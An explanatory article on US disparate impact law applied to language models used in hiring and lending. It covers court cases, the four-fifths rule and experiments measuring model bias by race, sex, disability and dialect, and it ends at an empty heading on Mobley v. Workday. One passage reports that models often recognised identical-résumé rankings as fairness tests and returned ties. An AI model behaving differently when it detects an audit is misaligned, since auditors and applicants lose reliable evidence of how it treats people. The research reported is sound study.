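# Disparate impact law and language models in hiring and lending

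## The legal tests and the place of language models in hiring and lending

Disparate impact is a doctrine of US discrimination law under which a neutral practice is unlawful if it harms one protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. Members of a protected group share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. On the established reading, the harm need not be intentional. EU law has a close counterpart called indirect discrimination. The doctrine developed around diploma requirements and pencil-and-paper tests. Courts now have to apply it to large language models, programs that learn to read and write from very large amounts of text, because employers and lenders have started using them on applicants.

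The main statute for hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Other statutes cover age and disability, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. The federal government is no longer willing to enforce everything Title VII provides. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which is responsible for Title VII, turned against disparate impact in 2025 and 2026, as did other federal agencies. The doctrine is still in the statute, though, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. Many states and cities also have their own discrimination laws.

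### Where a model enters the decision

An employer with a thousand résumés for one post can use a language model at several points. The model can parse each résumé, turning a loosely formatted document into fields for skills, jobs and degrees. It can score how well each résumé fits the job posting, or rank them all. It can also write a short summary for a recruiter, who may then never open the original. Anyone with the records can later compare scores across groups, but a summary that omits a candidate's best qualification is much harder to catch.

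Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, describe how they used language models to score roughly 10,000 real pairings of candidates with jobs from 2023 and 2024. They work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model, and that is a reason for caution about their comparisons but not about their description of the setup. A parser removed each candidate's name, location and phone number and sorted the rest of the résumé into standard sections. The prompt contained the masked résumé, the job description and six criteria, including relevant experience, skills, seniority and education. It ended with an instruction in capitals not to judge anyone on race, gender, disability or several other traits. The model returned a score, and the researchers used the median score as the cut-off between selected and rejected candidates.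 With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a thousand of these judgements cost about $10.50, so an employer has little financial reason not to score every application.

It is harder to establish how many employers use language models in hiring. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) describes their use in résumé screening as expanding rapidly but gives no count. Anzenberg and colleagues repeat a figure that over 98% of Fortune 500 companies automate some part of recruitment. That figure dates from 2019, before the current kind of model existed, and would include companies that used only a simple keyword filter. It is evidence that there was plenty of older software for language models to replace, but it is little evidence of how many employers use them now.

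*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) lists consumer finance among the fields where algorithmic tools have become common. This doesn't show that lenders use language models to make decisions, because conventional credit scoring works from numerical fields such as payment history. A language model could instead be used on the rest of the loan file, which may include bank statements, pay slips and a letter explaining a missed payment. It can extract income figures, summarise the file for the underwriter who makes the decision, or recommend a decision. These documents also contain cues that a numerical credit score leaves out. For example, a borrower who attributes a gap in earnings to maternity leave discloses her sex.

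### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment is the US term for treating a person differently because of a protected trait. If a warehouse manager tells a language model to take ten points off any woman who applies for the night shift, and the model complies, that is disparate treatment. Using a model makes little legal difference, since the manager could have done the same by hand. Now suppose the manager asks only for candidates with an unbroken work history, and a parser has already removed the names. The model applies the criterion evenly, but women pass less often because more of them have taken years out to raise children. A woman and a man with the same gap are treated the same way, so a claim would have to rest on disparate impact.

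Whether a claim is for disparate treatment or disparate impact decides what each side has to prove. In a treatment case, the plaintiff must prove a discriminatory motive, although a court can sometimes infer one from the difference in treatment. The employer cannot plead business necessity, because *Title 42* of the U.S. Code rules it out as a defence to intentional discrimination. In an impact case, the plaintiff does not have to prove motive, and the parties argue about the numbers and whether the practice was justified.

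Some language model behavior is hard to classify as either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Suppose a researcher runs a matched-application test, submitting the same résumé twice and changing only the name from Emily to Lakisha, and the model returns a lower score the second time. The score fell because of a racial cue, which looks like disparate treatment. But the employer never asked for that and may have told the model not to do it, and it is unclear whose motive a court would examine. A plaintiff therefore has good reason to plead disparate impact as well, which does not require proof of motive.

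### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

The doctrine starts with the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Duke Power's generating station in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before Title VII took effect, the company employed Black workers there only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the four departments reserved for white workers. On July 2, 1965, the day the statute took effect, the company began to require new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high school diploma. Neither requirement mentioned race, but in the 1960 census 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate EEOC case about a set of tests that included the same two, 58% of white people passed, compared with 6% of Black people.

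A company vice president testified that Duke Power adopted the requirements because it judged that they would generally improve the workforce. Nobody had studied whether they did, and white employees hired before the diploma rule had continued to work satisfactorily without diplomas. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the company had paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school. The Supreme Court did not disturb that finding but still ruled against Duke Power. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that the employer must show a manifest relationship between a requirement and the job. Employers could still use tests, but a test had to "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

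In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a five-to-four majority of the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases harder to win. At two companies' salmon canneries in Alaska, nonwhite workers filled most of the unskilled jobs on the cannery lines, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs off the lines. The majority held that the plaintiffs should have compared the racial makeup of the better-paid jobs with that of the qualified people in the relevant labour market, not with that of the cannery lines. The plaintiffs also had to identify the particular hiring practice that caused the disparity. The employer then had only to produce some evidence of a business justification. The burden of persuasion stayed with the plaintiffs throughout, so they had to convince the court that the justification was inadequate.

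Congress responded with a bill in 1990, which President George H. W. Bush vetoed. Haney López, in *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, traces the compromise that followed to Justice Clarence Thomas's bruising confirmation hearing, after which both sides wanted a deal. The 1991 Act wrote a disparate impact test into Title VII and placed the burden of proving business necessity on the employer. It kept the *Wards Cove* requirement that the plaintiff identify a particular practice, but added an exception that could matter a good deal for software.

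### The three steps

Title VII's disparate impact test is in section 2000e-2(k) of Title 42. The plaintiff must first demonstrate that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact. Lawyers call this the prima facie case. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by demonstrating that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity. Title VII defines "demonstrates" to require both producing evidence and persuading the court, so the side that must demonstrate a point loses it if the evidence is evenly balanced.

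The "particular practice" isn't obvious when an employer uses a language model. A plaintiff could challenge the model, the prompt, the cut-off score or the whole process, including the recruiter. Under an exception in the 1991 Act, a court may analyse a decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". A language model's score seems a strong candidate for this exception, because an employer will struggle to determine how much of it came from the education section and how much from the job titles. The exception probably doesn't cover an entire hiring pipeline if the employer has records of who passed the model's screen and who passed the interview. A plaintiff can challenge a single stage even if the final hires are balanced, under an earlier holding that the *Wards Cove* majority repeated.

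To prove job-relatedness, employers usually turn to validation, which is evidence that a selection procedure measures or predicts job performance. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) issued jointly with three other federal agencies, accept evidence that scores correlate with later job performance, that the test samples the content of the job, or that it measures a characteristic the job requires. A language model could in principle meet any of these standards, but the employer needs data about the job in question. Arguing that the model is generally capable is not much better than Duke Power's argument for a general intelligence test. Under the Guidelines, evidence that justifies using a tool as a pass/fail screen may also be too weak to justify using it to rank applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability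 Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, would require much less of the employer, only a rational link to a valid business purpose, but it does not bind the courts.

Some of the argument over justification is about what causes gaps in scores, and Yu and colleagues have tried to measure those causes. They built about 60,800 synthetic résumés for five occupations from US population data to separate the part of a gap that comes through education and years of experience from the part that comes through names and home states. They count any direct effect of the protected trait separately. If white applicants average six points more than Black applicants, the method might attribute four points to qualifications and two to names and home states, and an employer would find those two very hard to defend. Yu and colleagues label the part that comes through qualifications "business necessity",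 though they caution that the sorting depends on context. The label is too generous as a statement of law, because an employer can lose a case over a qualification, as Duke Power did over its diploma requirement.

Raghavan and Kim note that plaintiffs rarely win by showing a less discriminatory alternative. The *Wards Cove* majority required the alternative to be equally effective, taking its cost into account. The 1991 Act instead ties the concept to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision, which leaves room to argue about how closely an alternative must match the employer's practice in effectiveness and cost. Software might make this part of a case easier to prove. At the prices above, an employer can run the same 10,000 résumés through a reworded prompt for about a hundred dollars and compare the results by group. A plaintiff's expert could do the same with access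 to the résumés and the tool.

### How large a gap counts

The statute sets no threshold for a disparity. The best-known yardstick is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines. It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. The federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact.

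Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants go through a model's screen, and 400 of the white applicants and 300 of the Black applicants pass. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. To check whether luck could explain the gap, assume that both groups really have the same chance of passing. The best estimate of that chance is the pooled rate, 700 out of 2,000, or 35%. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance, is then

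√(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.021

The actual gap of 0.10 is about 4.7 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about three times in a million.

If the pool shrinks to ten applicants from each group, with four white and three Black applicants passing, the impact ratio is still 0.75. But the standard error is now 0.21, so the gap is less than half of one standard error and would disappear if one more Black applicant passed. The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, where the ratio is well above 0.8 but chance would seldom produce such a gap.

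| Applicants per group | White applicants passing | Black applicants passing | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,800 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

Courts look at statistical significance because a plaintiff's prima facie case must show that the practice caused the disparity, and a ratio from twenty applicants can't distinguish the effect of the practice from chance. A common convention treats a gap as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to about two standard errors. Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact when the numbers are small and the difference isn't significant, and a smaller difference may count when it is both statistically and practically significant. Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law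 that a plaintiff can win with a ratio above 0.8 and lose with one below it. A ratio of 0.81 therefore doesn't establish legal compliance, even if an employer or a vendor (the company that supplies a tool) advertises it that way.

Statistical significance is also an imperfect test, because almost any difference becomes significant with enough applicants, and a cheap language model makes very large applicant pools easy to process. This is one reason some courts also ask whether a gap is big enough to matter in practice. The impact ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, a firm that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the four-fifths rule, while a firm that hires 90% and 73% passes despite a gap of 17 percentage points.

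The EEOC intends to withdraw its part of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Since courts have never treated the four-fifths rule as binding, its withdrawal should change what agencies do more than what private plaintiffs have to prove.

These calculations require a pass or fail decision for each applicant, which a language model often doesn't make. If it gives scores, the impact ratio depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. The 1991 Act forbids different cut-offs by race or sex, but an employer can choose the single cut-off that produces the best ratio. One group may still cluster near the top of the list and another just above the cut-off, so a recruiter who calls people from the top down will reach the higher-scoring group first. Generated summaries are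 even harder to test statistically. If a model tends to describe men as "outstanding" and equally qualified women as "dependable", there are no selection rates to compare. Raghavan and Kim consider these tests ill-suited to such systems.

### A rule nobody wrote

Duke Power's managers chose their requirements and could be asked in court to explain them, whereas a language model's preferences come from its training. Its developer first trains it on a large amount of text, then uses alignment training to teach it to follow instructions and human norms, including refusing openly biased requests. The model will therefore usually refuse if the warehouse manager asks it to take ten points off for women. This prevents some of the crudest disparate treatment, but it doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. In the Eightfold experiment, all nine general-purpose models worked from résumés without names and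 were explicitly told to ignore race and gender, yet every one had an impact ratio below 0.8 for at least one combination of race and sex. Those ratios don't account for real differences in qualifications, so they don't show that the models were unfair to anyone, but they are the kind of evidence a plaintiff starts with in a disparate impact case.

An employer that has to justify a statistical disparity must defend a scoring rule it can't inspect. The prompt lists criteria but not the weight the model gave to each, and neither the employer nor the vendor set those weights. If asked for its reasons, the model generates an explanation that may not describe how it reached the score. This doesn't excuse the employer, because under *Griggs* a lack of intent is no defence. But the only practical way to find out what the rule does is to compare the scores of a great many applicants by group. A rejected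 applicant has at most one score, and the rest are held by the employer or, often, by a vendor the applicant has never dealt with.

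## Experiments: what language models do with race, sex and disability

Real applicants differ in many ways besides race and sex, so it is hard to say why one group scores lower than another. Researchers therefore use matched-application tests, which compare applications that differ only in the trait or a cue to it. Economists have run these tests on human employers for decades. In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

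Most recent experiments on language models have not repeated that result. Given identical applications, current models tend to treat Black candidates and women about the same as white candidates and men, or slightly better. Disabled candidates do slightly worse on average. Black applicants may do much worse when the way they write, rather than their name, indicates their race. The details of the findings conflict a good deal, partly because the researchers gave the models different tasks.

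### Candidates with stated traits

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on hiring for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they drew 100 candidate profiles from public labour-market data, with education, experience, grades and skills recorded as numbers. They used GPT-4o to help turn the profiles into realistic résumés, then made eight versions of each résumé by inserting a short block that stated the candidate's sex and race (Black or white), and whether the candidate reported a disability. A model read the job requirements and two résumés from different profiles, then chose one by answering "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 choices.

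The two candidates in a pair usually differed in qualifications as well as in protected traits, so Wang and colleagues used a regression to separate the two. For the 20 models that had been through alignment training, it gave

log(odds of choosing A over B) = 0.119 × sex + 0.079 × race − 0.066 × disability + qualifications + order on the page

Each term is the difference between the two candidates. The sex term, for example, is 1 if A is a woman and B a man, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they are the same sex. Taking exponentials turns the three coefficients into odds of 1.13, 1.08 and 0.94. Aligned models therefore chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability. They would choose a woman over a man with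 the same résumé about 53 times in 100.

These preferences are modest. In the same regression, a year of education had a coefficient of 0.122 and a year of work experience 0.522, so being a woman had about the same effect as one extra year of education, but a smaller effect than three months of experience. A difference of that size will seldom get a weak candidate chosen or a strong one rejected, but it will often decide between similar candidates, and a popular vacancy attracts many of them.

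All 20 aligned models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. Results for disability varied more, with a penalty on average but an advantage in some models. The penalty was larger in occupations that employ more disabled people, and also for candidates without any work experience. For these candidates, the coefficients imply that a disability lowered the odds by about 11%.

### Before and after alignment training

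Wang and colleagues compared ten pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but one was a base model, which has been through only the first stage of training, and the other was an aligned model. Alignment training increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413% and the disability penalty by 152%. Since the two models in a pair share nearly everything before alignment training, it's reasonable to attribute the differences to it.

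The percentages need careful reading, though, because the base models chose almost at random. Qualifications and protected traits together explained essentially none of their decisions. Alignment training made the models respond to the whole résumé, and it multiplied the weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. The weights on being a woman and on being Black grew about fivefold, only a little more than the weights on qualifications, while the weight on disability grew less, by a factor of two and a half. Measured in years of education, the penalty for disability shrank from about 1.6 years in the base models to 0.9 in the aligned ones.

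Before alignment training, the model could barely distinguish between candidates. Afterwards it could, and disability was one of the differences it responded to. The 152% figure is therefore not evidence that the training singled out disabled people for worse treatment. Disabled applicants are still worse off in practice, because an employer would use the aligned model.

Alignment training helped women and Black candidates but hurt disabled candidates. Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their sample with fully open data. Of 110,295 safety-related training examples, 5.8% mention gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The gap is wider among examples about how people treat or perceive the group, where disability appears 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. Among examples that argue for the group's equality, disability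 appears 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

Wang and colleagues also changed one label on one résumé, such as "disabled", and measured how far the change moved the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate. At the last layer of the larger Olmo-3 model, alignment training had raised this measure by 0.267 for women and 0.440 for Black candidates, and lowered it by 0.083 for disabled candidates. This locates the behaviour inside the model without explaining where it came from. The training-data explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not retrain a model on more balanced data to see whether the penalty would go away.

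### The comparison with human employers

Wang and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 review by Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert of 169 experiments on human employers. The language model figures below are averages of the separate estimates for each model, so the race figure is 9% rather than 8%.

| Comparison | Human employers | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 4% more | 13% more |
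| Black against white candidates | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled against non-disabled candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The two columns measure slightly different things, because human employers in these experiments could call back both candidates or neither, while the models had to pick one. The human benchmark for race also varies a lot. In a large experiment at Fortune 500 firms that Kline, Rose and Walters reported in 2022, Black applicants got only about 9% fewer responses. Even so, human employers penalised Black and disabled applicants on every benchmark Wang and colleagues used, and by more than the models did. An employer who replaced its recruiters with one of these models might well discriminate less against both groups overall, but that would not justify marking down a particular applicant for a disability.

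### Names instead of labels

Real résumés rarely state the applicant's race, so most researchers use names to signal it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. The model saw one profile at a time, with a real entry-level job posting, and answered yes or no on whether to call the applicant back. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

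GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, called back white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, from 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations, but their older generation consists of a single model. The newer models also differ from one another. A small Llama model had the 3.0-point gap in favour of Black names, and a larger Llama released four months later had almost none.

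The gap may be disappearing in still newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring and two other kinds of decision. They planned 36 comparisons between groups, and none remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. In hiring, résumés with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, and callback rates for the two groups differed by 0.2 percentage points when just over half of all candidates passed. They used only 12 base résumés for hiring, so they could have missed a small bias that depends on the type of job.

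When a model in Vohra and Ravikiran's study ranked four copies of one résumé under different names, it declared a tie every time. They later asked the models, in an open question, what such a request had been for, and 89% of the answers identified a test of fairness or bias. This doesn't prove that the ties concealed a preference, since the models also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. But a vendor who reports perfect equality on identical résumés has learned very little about how the tool ranks real ones. When the résumés also varied in quality, only 2% of answers mentioned a fairness test, and the ties disappeared. Being listed first then helped a candidate at least as much as any name did.

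### Why the results conflict

Language models favoured men in one recent experiment, though they have favoured women in others. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 anonymised résumés. They made twelve versions of each résumé, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race varied from model to model.

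One reason for the difference is that the questions differed, since a model can choose a woman for the job and still suggest paying her less. Another is the choice of models, which included GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama and Mistral. The largest reason may be that the male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues tested the two kinds of cue separately on 300 of the résumés, with four of the models and two recruiter roles. The male-coded wording raised the salary in all eight combinations. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Much of the apparent preference for men was therefore a preference for male-coded wording.

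The wording of a job advertisement can also affect a model's recommendations. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models that anyone can download and run. They stated each candidate's sex or race and asked the model to score, from 1 to 10, how strongly it would recommend the job to that person. Women averaged 7.53 for advertisements with words like "collaborative" and 6.72 for those with words like "competitive". The average for men fell less, from 7.11 to 6.85. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this a penalty for women, but women scored only 0.13 points below men for the competitive advertisements and 0.42 points above them for the collaborative ones.

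Their results on race follow the same pattern. When the advertisement asked for "cultural fit" and polish instead of stressing equal opportunity, the average score for Black candidates dropped from 8.45 to 6.25, while the average for white candidates dropped from 7.16 to 6.16. Black candidates' lead therefore shrank from 1.29 points to 0.09. An employer who tested the tool with only one style of advertisement could conclude either that it favors Black candidates or that it scores the two groups about equally, depending on the style.

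Small changes to the task can also reverse a result. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that, for software engineering jobs, models chose white applicants more often than Black applicants when they could decline to choose between equally qualified candidates, but not when they had to pick one. Keita and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context, and gaps of up to 12 percentage points opened in favour of Black and female candidates. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues on about 361,000 résumés, in which a GPT model scored women higher but Black men lower. Wang and colleagues looked for such an interaction between race and sex and found none.

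| Experiment | Cue | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Stated traits | Choose one of two | Women 13% and Black candidates 8% more often |
| Gao and colleagues | Names | Callback, yes or no | Newer models: no clear gap, or up to 3.0 points for Black names and 5.8 for women |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Names | Rating, callback and ranking | No difference after correction |
| Keita and colleagues | Names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and wording | Salary estimate | Men 1.0% to 2.8% higher, race varies by model |
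| Kitahara and Yamaguchi | Stated traits | Score from 1 to 10 | Depends on the advertisement |

### Dialect and hidden associations

The most worrying results for Black applicants come from experiments that never mention race or use a name. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English, and the models suggested less prestigious jobs for the writer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that the same models were comparatively positive about African Americans when a prompt named the group. The contrast was sharpest in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4. That training seemed to improve what the models wrote about race without removing the prejudice about dialect.

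Newer models show the same split. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models in early 2026. In one experiment, the models read short biographies that differed only in the person's first name and rated whether that person was hireable. All 19 models rated people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. In another experiment, the models read short self-introductions with the same content in standard English and in African American Vernacular English. They rated the writers hireable 30.5 percentage points less often for the dialect versions, and the gap was in the same direction for all 19 models.

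Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that is easiest to check for. Anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha", but few auditors rewrite a text in another dialect. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it. The dialect result also comes from only 15 pairs of introductions, which Törnberg filled with dialect features that few people would use in a résumé. The finding matters more for tools that score chat messages or transcripts of recorded interviews. Ranking tools may be especially prone to dialect bias, because *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a larger penalty when a model compares two texts directly than when it judges each alone.

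Other experiments look for associations that do not appear in a model's answers to direct questions. Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test for this purpose. The model receives a mixed list of words about careers and families and must assign a name, such as Ben or Julia, to each word. The score is the share of career words given to the man plus the share of family words given to the woman, minus one. It is 1 if every answer fits the stereotype and 0 if the answers are balanced. Models that showed little bias on direct questions showed clear stereotypes on this test.

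Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated it for 15 stereotypes about race, sex, religion and health. They compared results with and without reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. Reasoning reduced the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, against 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. An employer could therefore change a tool's behaviour by switching reasoning on or off, perhaps to save money.

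Alignment training may even strengthen some of these associations. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared the same models before and after alignment and found that the aligned versions were more likely to pair "black" with words such as "guilty" when the context was ambiguous. The paper proposes that alignment had made the models less likely to read "black" as a reference to race, so their restraints on racial topics were not triggered. A word-association score can help explain why a tool reacts to a cue, but it doesn't show that the tool ever rejected anyone because of it.

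### What the experiments can prove in law

A matched test shows that a trait, or a cue to it, changed a decision, which points to disparate treatment. Under the 1991 Act, it is enough that race or sex was a motivating factor, even if it was not the main one. A preference worth three months of experience could meet that standard, if a court accepts that a model's learned preference can count as anyone's motive. Title VII also protects men and white people, and the results of Wang and colleagues give them the more obvious claim. Disabled applicants would sue under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

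A published experiment is only background evidence about a particular employer. The plaintiff needs a test of the tool that the employer used, with the employer's prompt and settings, because these can change the result. The test also needs many pairs, because a consistent preference over thousands of pairs is much harder to explain away than a single changed answer. If a rejected applicant reruns her own application under a white-sounding name and the answer changes to yes, the change may reflect how the model reacts to that particular name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model that Gao and colleagues found to favour white names, gave the two names different answers in 1,396 of their pairs, and in 443 of those it preferred the Black name.

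Proving disparate impact requires the outcomes of a real applicant pool, which matched tests do not provide. The effects in matched tests may be too small to show up in those outcomes. If men and women were equally qualified and a model chose women 13% more often, the impact ratio for men would be about 0.89, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. Conversely, a tool can pass every matched test and still produce a large disparity, because groups differ in their work histories, their degrees and how they describe themselves. For example, a model may apply the preference for "decisive" over "empathetic" equally to everyone, but if more men describe themselves as decisive, more men will benefit. A penalty for dialect works in a similar way, although a plaintiff might also argue that it is a stand-in for race.

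*PopResume*, Yu and colleagues' method for tracing the causes of a gap, tries to connect the two kinds of evidence. It measures how much of a gap runs through qualifications, how much runs through proxies such as names and home states, and how much is direct, meaning that it remains when all of those stay fixed. Yu and colleagues applied it to 120 combinations of model, occupation, trait and résumé format. Only six showed a gap that ran through qualifications alone. In 53, qualifications and proxies both contributed.

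In another six cases, the direct and indirect effects cancelled out. An audit of selection rates would find no problem in these cases, even though the trait changed individual scores. The distinction between direct and indirect effects is less clear than the labels suggest, however. Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases where the résumé did not openly reveal the trait. These effects must have come through other cues in the text, which a court might well call proxies.

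The Eightfold data are the closest in this section to disparate impact evidence because they come from real applicants. Anzenberg and colleagues report that GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian applicants, 68.5% of white applicants, 65.9% of Black applicants and 59.3% of Native American applicants. Measured against the Asian rate, the impact ratio was 0.86 for Black applicants and 0.77 for Native American applicants. The margin of error on the 0.77 is about 0.07, so the true ratio could be 0.8 or higher, even with roughly 10,000 applications. Across the nine general-purpose models, the lowest ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. The parser had already deleted every name, so a matched test that swapped names on the original résumés would have shown no difference.

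## Mobley v. Workday: suing the maker of a screening tool

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has been rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday's software. He sent one application, to the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers, and *Mobley v. Workday* has become the leading US case on whether a vendor is liable when its screening tool discriminates. Nearly four years after he sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The rulings so far mostly concern who can sue whom and who has to hand over evidence.

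### Workday as the employers' agent

Mobley filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021 and sued in February 2023, three months after the agency dismissed it, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). The federal court in San Francisco dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. The court thought one man's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and it could not tell whose use of the tools he was challenging, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). The EEOC, which has since changed its position on disparate impact, supported his amended complaint.

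Workday's main defence was that it is a software vendor. Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence in July 2024, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. She started from the definition of an employer, which in all three statutes includes "any agent" of an employer, so the statutes forbid agents to do whatever they forbid employers to do.

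Appeals courts elsewhere had already applied this to outside firms that take over a function employers traditionally perform. In a 1982 case, a benefits administrator used mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women, and the court held the administrator liable as the employer's agent. Lin reasoned that rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional employer functions too, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had handed those functions to Workday. Workday's website advertised software that could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and one rejection came at 1:50 a.m., when a recruiter was unlikely to have made the decision.

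Under Lin's ruling, whether a software company is an agent depends on whether its tool helps to make the hiring decision. It makes no difference whether a person or a program does the deciding. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet is not an agent, because it has no part in the decision. Neither is the company whose email program delivers the rejections.

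Her test is hard to apply to general-purpose language models. If a recruiter pastes fifty résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five, the model takes part in the decision in a way a spreadsheet doesn't. But its developer may never have offered to screen applicants for anyone and may not know the recruiter exists, so it seems a stretch to call that developer the employer's agent. A vendor that builds the same model into a hiring product and sells it to employers looks much more like Workday.

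Workday also relied on a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, held that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents. Lin distinguished that case because Workday is not an individual of limited means, and because employers can control their supervisors far more closely than a vendor's algorithm. She also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used the tool without knowing this would have no discriminatory intent, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor were liable as an agent.

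That example is a good argument for vendor liability in disparate treatment cases. It is a weaker argument in disparate impact cases, where an employer's ignorance is no defence and the applicant could still sue the employer. The practical argument for suing the vendor is stronger, because an applicant who suspects one tool of rejecting him at a hundred companies would otherwise need a hundred lawsuits, each with too few applicants like him to show a pattern.

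Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday is an employment agency, because he alleged only that it screens people who have already applied, not that it finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, reasoning that even if Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, that wouldn't show it intended them. He may ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent turns up.

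### What a hundred rejections show

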